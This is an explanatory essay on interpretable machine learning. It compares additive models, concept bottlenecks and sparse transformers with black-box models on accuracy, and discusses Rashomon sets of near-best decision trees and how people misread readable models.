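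Including pairs of features can make an EBM much more accurate. On a standard dataset about bicycle hire, Koike reports a typical error of 142 for a linear model, 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with them. This is probably because the effect of one feature depends on another. For instance, the hour of the day affects bicycle hire differently on working days and at weekends.

But each pair adds another surface to inspect, and Koike argues that the curves and surfaces in an EBM are often too irregular to check against what experts know. *BAM* restricts the model to 15 components, each a single hill or valley over two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66, so using simpler shapes lost some of the accuracy gained by adding pairs.

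### What an additive model revealed about pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same mistake and others that nobody could see.

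Caruana and colleagues returned to these records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that included pairs of features. This model also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible in its asthma term. The pattern arose because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care.

Doctors can correct an additive model by changing the asthma term. This is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because a related column, such as one for wheezing, might then pick up the same effect. Setting the term to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't reveal the true risk for an untreated patient with asthma, which the records don't contain.

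An analyst could also have found the problem in the neural network by switching asthma on and off and comparing the predictions, but only if she had thought to test asthma. The additive model displays every term, so a doctor can notice a strange one without suspecting it beforehand.

### How large is the accuracy gap on tables?

The older evidence mostly favoured readable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. In FICO's 2018 challenge, the accuracy of the winning rule set was within about two percentage points of that of the most accurate model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, concludes that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular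 data.

Since then, the competition has become stronger. One rival is *boosted trees*, a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Another is the *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training.

Some recent comparisons still find no meaningful gap. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that an EBM scored 0.8430 at predicting heart disease from survey answers, compared with 0.8439 for boosted trees and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The researchers had decided in advance that differences under 0.005 were too small to matter. The EBM also processed 88,413 people's answers in a tenth of a second, while the foundation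 model took about 19 minutes.

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce similar results from the documentation of the EBM software. They use AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
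| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Three datasets are too few to settle the matter, particularly when the results come from the documentation of the method that does best. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, using 51 datasets selected from 1,053 because they represented real prediction problems. It rates each method with Elo scores, as in chess. A method that leads another by 400 points should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses. The scale is set so that a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

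*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. The table below also gives each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, where lower is better. The last two columns cover only the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number, such as a price.

| Method | Elo, all 51 | Gap, all 51 | Elo, numbers | Gap, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
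| Best foundation model (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 435 | 38.7% |

The EBM trails boosted trees by 156 Elo points. The usual Elo formula turns a lead of d points into an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so boosted trees should beat the EBM on about 71 percent of datasets, and the best foundation model should beat it on about 98 percent.

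Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. The EBM looks better when judged by the size of the gap, since it is only 3.5 percentage points behind boosted trees. The foundation model has a large lead on both measures.

Part of the EBM's deficit comes from tuning. The table shows the best boosted-tree, EBM and linear entries. For each, the researchers tried many settings and combined several versions. With default settings, the EBM has 1,192 points, about the same as LightGBM's 1,184, though CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, has 1,361. Combining several versions may make an EBM harder to read.

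*TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points in accuracy, or 20 to 40 fewer mistakes per thousand cases. Some of today's leading foundation models are newer than that comparison.

In these benchmarks, readable models now lose some accuracy on average on tabular data, especially when predicting numbers, contrary to the claim that they lose none. But the loss can be negligible, as the heart-disease result shows. A hospital or bank can't work out its own loss from an average over 51 datasets, so it has to run the comparison on its own data.

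The leaderboard also has no short rule lists or small optimal trees, which are easier to read than an EBM. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but included no black boxes. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly did best, and linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage and most other methods were hard to tell apart. So a lender making yes-or-no decisions may lose little accuracy by choosing rules over an EBM, but someone predicting prices could lose a lot by choosing a linear model.

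One cause of the gap is that additive models usually include interactions between no more than two features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Researchers are also trying to make foundation models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 design in which a pretrained network produces the curves of an additive model in one step. People could interpret these curves, but not the network itself.

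### Images and raw signals

A column in a loan table means the same thing in every row, but the same pixel may show part of a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a rule or curve for each pixel would explain very little. The same is true of individual readings in a sound recording. If experts can extract meaningful measurements from a signal, such as a patient's heart rate, they can put these in a table and use the methods above. Otherwise, a neural network usually has to find the meaningful parts, and people can read only the steps that follow.

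Prototype networks make the comparison step readable. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, comes from the 2019 paper *This Looks Like That*. To classify birds, it works as follows:

1. A neural network divides a photograph into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. Training adjusts the network and a set of *prototypes*, ten for each species. It rewards photographs for having a patch close to a prototype of their own species, and penalises closeness to prototypes of other species.
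3. The program replaces each prototype with the closest real patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can look at it.
4. It fits weights that turn the similarities into a score for each species.

If a bird's head has a similarity of 3 to a stored prototype of a sparrow's head, and that prototype has a weight of 1.2, the match adds 3.6 to the sparrow score. A reader can check this arithmetic and look at both patches, but the neural network still computes their similarity. The designers reported losing at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ordinary networks they started from.

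In a *concept bottleneck* model, one part predicts concepts such as "yellow wing" or "hooked beak" from a photograph of a bird, and another part predicts the species from those concepts alone. People label each training photograph with both the concepts and the species. If a user sees that the model predicted the wrong wing colour, they can correct it, and the second part then recalculates the species.

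In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues compared the accuracy of this design with that of ordinary networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network was right about 82 percent of the time. A bottleneck model was right about 76 percent of the time when they trained its two parts separately, and about 80 percent when they trained them together. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck model was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. The results probably differ because doctors already grade knees using a short list of signs, whereas a photograph may contain clues to a bird's species that aren't on the list of concepts, and the second part of the model can't use them.

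Researchers disagree about how widely interpretability reduces accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* maintains that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer-vision benchmarks. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, accepts that they can compete on tabular data but treats images and language as different. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretable. ProtoPNet comes close to an ordinary network's accuracy, but most of its computation happens in a network that people can't read. People can read every part of a two-rule credit model, but nobody has built a comparably readable model that can identify 200 species of bird from raw pixels.

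## Can a language model be built to be interpretable?

Short rules and additive tables fail on text for much the same reason they fail on photographs. The fifth word of a letter, like a pixel, has no fixed meaning. Scoring each word wherever it occurs doesn't solve this, because a purely additive model has to give each word a single score. The word "never" counts in the writer's favour in "I have never paid late" but against her in "I have never paid on time". Adding a term for every pair of words would require about five billion terms for a vocabulary of 100,000, and the model would still miss meanings that depend on longer phrases.

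The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that linear and additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. Designers therefore keep a large neural network and make only part of it readable. The survey counts a design as interpretable if the readable part lies on the path to the output, so that changing that part changes what the model writes. This is a much lower standard than the one the two-rule credit model meets.

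One detailed attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say that they don't claim people can understand the entire model. The guarantee covers which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts resemble it.

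### Where the concepts come from

A concept bottleneck needs training examples with concept labels, and nobody could label a trillion words by hand. Guide Labs automated the job:

1. Mistral Small, an existing language model, tagged 44 million short passages with phrases for their topic, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million distinct tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral Small graded how coherent each cluster was, and the team discarded about 17,000.
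3. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. With about 130 extra labels for tone, demographic groups and safety-related categories, the final list has 33,732 entries.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to any passage and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The labels are noisy. On passages kept out of the smaller model's training, Mistral Small rated that model's choices 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means a weak link to the passage and 3 a moderate one. People who rated samples of the earlier labels scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

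### From concepts to words

Steerling learned by filling in blanks in text. To predict a word, an ordinary neural network first condenses the surrounding text into 4,096 numbers, called the *hidden state*. In most language models, a final layer turns the hidden state directly into a score for every possible word. Steerling first splits the hidden state into named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the network learned without labels, and a *residual*, which is whatever the concepts leave over. Because the final layer is linear, the score for a word y splits in the same way:

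score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the activity of named concept i, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is its direction in the hidden state. The unnamed concepts have activities uⱼ and directions Uⱼ, ε is the residual, and W_y holds the final layer's weights for the word y. The product Kᵢ · W_y is how much concept i raises the score of y when fully active.

Suppose the model is completing "The bank refused the loan because her accounts were too", and only three concepts are active. These numbers are invented:

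| Part | Activity | Effect on "new" at full activity | Adds to "new" | Adds to "old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history (named) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Formal tone (named) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Setting "credit history" to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score for "new" by exactly 3.6, and calculating this requires no surrogate or sampling.

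Named concepts supply 3.8 of the 7 points for "new", or 54 percent, but only 0.9 of the 3.5-point difference that makes the model prefer "new" to "old", or 26 percent. "Credit history" explains why the sentence is about the age of accounts, but the choice of "new" over "old" comes mostly from the unnamed concept.

The designers train the model to predict words and to detect the labelled concepts. Each label applies to a whole passage, so training rewards the model for detecting a concept anywhere in it. If a concept's activity is 0.5 at one word, 0.2 at another and 0 elsewhere, its estimated chance of appearing in the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 percent. Two other training objectives push the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without duplicating them.

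### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

1. *Nativeness*: the quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes those quantities.
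3. *Validity*: training prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. *Interpretation*: the label people see accurately describes what the quantity encodes.
5. *Coverage*: the quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation openly reports the rest.

A model can meet the first three and fail the fourth. If a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, its label is incomplete even though the arithmetic is right. Researchers call this concept leakage.

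The definition is useful because it gives critics something specific to test. For edits at the concept layer, the formula predicts the effect exactly. But Guide Labs steers the model's writing by adding a concept's direction at earlier layers, and the change then passes through parts of the network that nobody can read, so the prediction is no longer exact. In an early version, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. After they trained the model to respond, steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale up to 2 that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the early version.

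Fill-in-the-blank training helps with validity for the question about prompt words. Many attribution methods replace a word with something absent from the model's training, but Steerling's training included blanks throughout. Guide Labs applies Integrated Gradients with the blank as the baseline. This method also uses inputs partway between the blank and the actual word, which did not appear in training, so the training only partly secures validity.

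The third question gets the weakest answer. In its launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promises to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. Madsen and colleagues claim only to find similar passages, and say they don't estimate what the model would have written without them.

### How much goes through named concepts?

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the absolute sizes of the three parts of a word's score and taking the share of the total that comes from concepts. In the example, this is 6.2 out of 7, or 89 percent. Steerling's measured average was 87.6 percent, and it rose to 89.3 percent after the company trained the model to follow instructions.

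These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of the prediction comes from named concepts alone. That share could be far lower. At each word, the finished model uses up to 32 named concepts and up to 128 unnamed ones. People can inspect an unnamed concept later and name it, but this is post-hoc explanation, with the difficulties described earlier for sparse autoencoders.

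The measure also ignores cancellation. If named concepts add 5 points, unnamed ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1, coverage is 91 percent even though the net score equals the residual's contribution.

The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts always add up to the original hidden state unless someone edits or removes one. Suppose the model had wrongly set "credit history" to 0.4 in the example. That concept would add 2 fewer points to "new", the residual would add 2 more, and the total would still be 7. An exact decomposition therefore doesn't show that the concepts were detected correctly, or that the prediction depended on detecting them.

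In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter worried that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The designers guard against this mainly by suppressing the residual at random during training, to train the model to work without it. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the concepts carry most of the signal, though the test doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones.

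*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no residual. Madsen and colleagues tried training without a residual but found that this reduced capability too much, so they kept it.

### Do the labels mean what they say?

Guide Labs had people check its labels in two stages. In the first, nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. Across 100 concepts, they judged that 55 percent of the lists they rated formed a recognisable idea, 27 percent were borderline and 17 percent were incoherent.

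In the second stage, eight people rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing who or what had written them:

| Name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The automatic label | 3.98 |
| Names written by other participants | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Label of a neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

So the automatic labels were at least as good as human ones, but this stage covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. It also tested only whether a label fits the passages it is attached to. It did not test whether the corresponding quantity inside Steerling encodes the same idea.

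A separate test addresses the second question by having Mistral Small rate how well each concept's label matches the words its direction promotes most. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that a significant share of the words are off-topic and 4 means minor noise. Mistral Small had also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so a blind spot in that model could affect the labels and the test of them in the same way.

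### What does it cost?

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on another 150 billion. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation:

| Model | Average score before instruction training | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
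| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. Before instruction training, Steerling scored about 11 percent below the other models' average, close to the 10 percent that Guide Labs advertises. Afterwards, it scored 26 percent below. Neither figure shows how much interpretability alone lowers scores, because the models also differ in their data, computation and training methods. Some of Steerling's early weaknesses had ordinary causes, such as too little mathematics and code in its training data.

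A better test compares models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this at several sizes, for models that fill in blanks and for models that predict the next word. They report a small penalty that does not grow with model size, which Ismail and colleagues had earlier called a "fixed tax".

The fitted curves are more favourable than that. For next-word models, ten times more computation reduced prediction error by about 13 percent without the concept layer and 15 percent with it. If these trends continued, interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues don't believe the faster improvement will last. They attribute it to the smallest models, which the concept layer handicaps because it makes up so much of them. It accounts for 89 percent of a model built around a 10-million-parameter network, compared with about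 4 percent of Steerling.

Steerling used about 250 times more computation than the largest concept models in this comparison. Its prediction error was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 forecast from the curves. The evidence suggests that the extra prediction error from the concept layer doesn't grow quickly with scale, but measuring it at 8 billion parameters would require an otherwise identical model without that layer.

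Larger models also scored better on Guide Labs' own interpretability measures. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that adding parameters mainly improved the detection of named concepts and their separation from unnamed ones, while adding data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. This is encouraging, since a larger network could plausibly have bypassed the concept layer in more ways. But none of these measures tests whether people can understand how the network arrives at its concepts.

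### The part nobody can read

About 96 percent of Steerling's parameters are in an ordinary neural network. The concept layer comes at the end, after that network has done most of the computation.

Suppose Dana's bank asks Steerling whether to lend to her, and the model writes "refuse". The decomposition might correctly show that a concept called "loan refusals" raised the score for that word. But this would be nearly useless to Dana, who wants to know whether her debt, her account age or her surname led the network to activate that concept. Ismail and colleagues propose tracing concepts back to the prompt with Integrated Gradients. This relies again on a method whose scores can't be relied on to predict the effect of changing the input, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed.

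The bank could still delete Dana's surname and rerun the model, as it could with any language model. With Steerling, the bank could also check which concepts changed.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced a platform that runs on Steerling and invited potential partners to get in touch. The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can test its claims, but the measurements reported here come from the company itself.

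### Making the network itself simpler

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's whole computation easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

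They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing the small circuits from the network severely damaged its performance on the tasks they handle.

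Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake when they tested it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of neural networks have correctly predicted a failure that researchers hadn't yet seen.

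The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even so, the bracket circuit's six main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find for someone who didn't know the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary network.

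Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, a much larger overhead than Steerling's. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way, and suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark.

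OpenAI's method lets people follow a small model's computation from input to output on a simple task, while Steerling lets them read the last step of a general-purpose model.

### Smaller lists of concepts

Before Steerling, researchers built concept bottlenecks into language models for narrower tasks. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) used concepts that people or ChatGPT specified, and warned that a missing or badly defined concept would skew the explanation. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built versions that classify text and versions that generate it. Their classifiers were competitive with black-box models and sometimes better.

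Classification suits this approach because a short list of concepts can cover most of the information the task requires. A model may need little more than concepts for world affairs, sport, business and technology to sort news articles. Writing an article takes far more information than any such list contains. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second, unlabelled path to the output and trained it not to carry information about the concepts. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues, designs with such a side path weaken the link between explanation and computation to improve performance. Steerling makes the same trade on a larger scale with its unnamed concepts and residual.

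The survey also covers designs without a list of named concepts. Backpack models give each word several fixed vectors for its different senses and add them up with weights that depend on the context. Mixture-of-experts models, which include some large commercial models, send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. People can record which sub-networks handled a word, but that doesn't explain what those sub-networks computed.

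### Do the leading laboratories build models this way?

The published evidence suggests that the leading laboratories don't build their strongest models to be interpretable. In November 2025, OpenAI's researchers rejected the idea of building such models as weight-sparse networks. In August 2026, Guide Labs still described reverse engineering after training as standard practice. Madsen and colleagues call an interpretable frontier model feasible but don't mention an existing one, which they would have had good reason to do. However, the laboratories disclose little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't rule out that some are built to be interpretable.

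### Who writes the list?

Madsen and colleagues present the fixed list of concepts as an answer to the Rashomon problem. Retraining the model changes its parameters, but every version's explanations use the same concepts, the same meaning of "absent" and the same arithmetic. This settles several choices that analysts would otherwise make, such as which baseline to use.

Building a language model to be interpretable doesn't make its explanations agree. One training run might attribute the word "refuse" mainly to "consumer debt" and another mainly to "credit history". Both decompositions would be exact, just as two of the lender's rules could yield different reasons that are both true. Each run also learns its own unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* acknowledges that "there is no ground truth that privileges one decomposition over another"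 when researchers break up a model's activations.

Guide Labs also shaped the list by choosing which texts to sample, how many clusters to form, how coherent a cluster had to be, and how similar two concepts had to be to be merged. About 38 percent of the concepts are scientific, while only 8 labels cover safety-related categories and 38 cover references to demographic groups. If the merging step had combined "young borrowers" with "new credit accounts", no explanation could name Dana's age separately from her credit history, even though the difference might still affect the output through an unnamed concept or the residual.

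So whoever writes the list now makes the choice. Guide Labs fixed its list before the model existed, so nobody could adjust it to suit a particular answer, the way the analyst at Dana's bank adjusted her settings. Fixing the list early protects against the same kind of selection as registering an analysis in advance, and it has the same weakness, since a list can be biased before anyone has seen a result.

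## Can people still misread or hand-pick an interpretable model?

Suppose Dana's bank gives up on explaining its forest and decides to use a model that people can read. It still has to choose one. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the FICO loan data and measured how much each model's loss grew when they scrambled a feature. Here are two of the models that people can read:

| Model | Accuracy | Scrambling card debt as a share of the limit | Scrambling recent credit inquiries |
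|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +23% | +2% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0% | +8% |

The first model relies heavily on card debt, while the second relies on it very little, probably because other features carry the same information. A bank could adopt the first to be known for caring about debt, or the second to avoid discussing it, and in either case publish the formula and describe it truthfully. Breiman warned, in a passage that Rudin quotes, that models like these can give "different pictures of nature's mechanism".

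Picking a different model changes how the decision is made, not just how it is explained. When the bank's analyst changed her SHAP settings, the forest still refused Dana for the same reasons. If she picks a decision tree instead, the tree makes the decision, so the reasons she reads off it are the real ones. Dana then gets a true account of her refusal, but she doesn't learn that the bank could have chosen an equally accurate model that would have approved her.

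### Listing every good tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced a program called TreeFARMS that lists all the near-best small trees for a dataset. It gives each tree a score,

score = error rate + λ × number of endpoints

and keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best one. Suppose λ is 0.01, ε is 10 percent, and the best tree has three endpoints and an error of 28 percent. Its score is 0.31, so the limit is 0.341. A tree with five endpoints gets onto the list if its error is at most 29.1 percent.

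With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. Like the rule-list program CORELS, TreeFARMS discards whole groups of models at once when no way of completing them could score well enough. CORELS looks for a single best list, but TreeFARMS keeps every tree under the limit. It saves memory by grouping subtrees that have the same score.

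The running times that Xin and colleagues report imply these totals:

| Data | Yes-or-no features | Tolerance (ε) | Near-best trees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest in Broward County | 12 | 10% | about 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| FICO loans | 17 | 10% | about 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| Votes in Congress | 32 | 15% | 1 | 17 seconds |

An analyst who used ordinary methods would not know how many alternatives she had. On the rearrest data, a random forest produced only about 200 of the 265,000 alternatives in about three seconds.

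These totals overstate the disagreement, partly because trees with the same questions in a different order count separately. The tolerance is also wide. In the example above, a three-endpoint tree could make 31 more mistakes per thousand applicants than the best one and still qualify. That is more than twice the gap between the forest and the rule sets on the FICO data.

How much the trees differ depends on the dataset. On a small benchmark called Monk2, the near-best trees start with many different questions, so someone who assumes that the first question is the most important would draw a different lesson from each tree. But when Xin and colleagues used data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, features recording how often the drivers went to bars were the most important in every good tree, so an analyst couldn't have picked a good tree that supported a very different conclusion.

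### Does the list answer the objection?

Rudin and colleagues think having many good models is mostly an advantage. Normally an expert looks at one model, spots a flaw, and waits while an analyst reformulates the problem and trains another. With a complete list of good models, the expert can filter out those with the flaw. Dana's bank could require that an extra late payment never improves anyone's chance of approval, and keep only the trees that comply. Rudin and colleagues demonstrate TimberTrek, a program for browsing such trees, on the 1,365 best trees for the rearrest data. They add that a complete list can show whether a fairer model of about the same accuracy exists.

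If a bank claims it had no alternative to the tree it chose, anyone with the data and the bank's settings can check by running TreeFARMS, which produces the same list of trees, and seeing what the others would have done. An outsider who suspects that the bank picked a convenient explanation of its forest rarely has anything as complete to check against.

However, somebody has to choose the settings. When Xin and colleagues halved λ and raised the tolerance to 15 percent, they got about 10¹² trees from the rearrest data. Somebody also chose the cut-offs that turned credit histories into yes-or-no features. A list of trees also leaves out additive models. Lenders rarely publish their data, so the only people who see the list may be those who chose a model from it.

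Involving experts can also bring back the problem that the list was meant to solve. Others can check a constraint that the bank wrote down beforehand, but Rudin and colleagues recommend interactive tools partly because users can find a model that matches their knowledge "even when that knowledge was not specified in advance". An expert who browses until a tree looks right is choosing the explanation she expected, much as the analyst did with SHAP. Her choice may well improve the model, since experts know things that the data don't show, but she can't then cite the tree as evidence that she was right.

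Choosing the fairest tree from a long list is also statistically risky, because some trees will look fair on the bank's past applicants by luck. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) cites work by Laufer and colleagues showing that near-best models that discriminate less in one population may not do so in another. The bank would therefore have to test its chosen tree on new applicants.

To answer questions about the data rather than about one model, Rudin and colleagues suggest using all the good models instead of choosing one. Their method, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each sample, and measures how a feature's importance varies across all of them.

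### A readable model can be a poor guide to causes

Lipton points out that the link between flu and vaccination in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. These invented figures show how:

| | Vaccinated | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of whom caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Younger people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
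| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

A linear model that uses only vaccination adds 1.2 percentage points of risk for people who had the vaccine. A model that also uses age subtracts 6 points. Both models are short, and their arithmetic is correct. Someone who reads the first model as advice will skip a vaccine that halves the risk in both age groups.

The additive model that treated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia had the same problem. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a feature closely tied to asthma and retraining the model would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for the other remedy, editing the term by hand. The tool can also smooth out a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87.

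*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues against such repairs. The model predicts who dies under the hospital's usual care, while the doctors want to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. On this view, the asthma term was a sign that people were using the model to answer the wrong question, and the model's designers responded by changing that term and any others that seemed counterintuitive.

 

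The objection is only partly persuasive, since editing the model does protect patients with asthma. But doctors notice the terms that surprise them, and a term they expect can be just as misleading about what would happen to a patient at home.

Zapata Gonzalez tries to prevent such errors during training. On simulated data, a model of energy use gave substantial importance to staffing, which had no causal link to energy use. When each model could use only the causes marked on a diagram, the energy model relied on the two real causes. This method requires someone to know the diagram already.

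### What happened when people could see the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. All the groups saw the same apartments and, for the ordinary ones, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

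In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, which was the clearest benefit in the experiments. But they followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-feature black box, even though people would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions on ordinary apartments.

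The researchers also tested people on an invented apartment that the model would greatly overprice. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

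In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and transparency no longer did any detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, but with the warning there was no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't.

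So the harm seems to come from where people direct their attention, and a warning or a prior estimate may prevent it. The participants were also amateurs who spent a few minutes on a linear model, and a loan officer who uses the same two rules every day might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who found the flaw by reading the weights, even though it hindered participants who were trying to get through a list of apartments.

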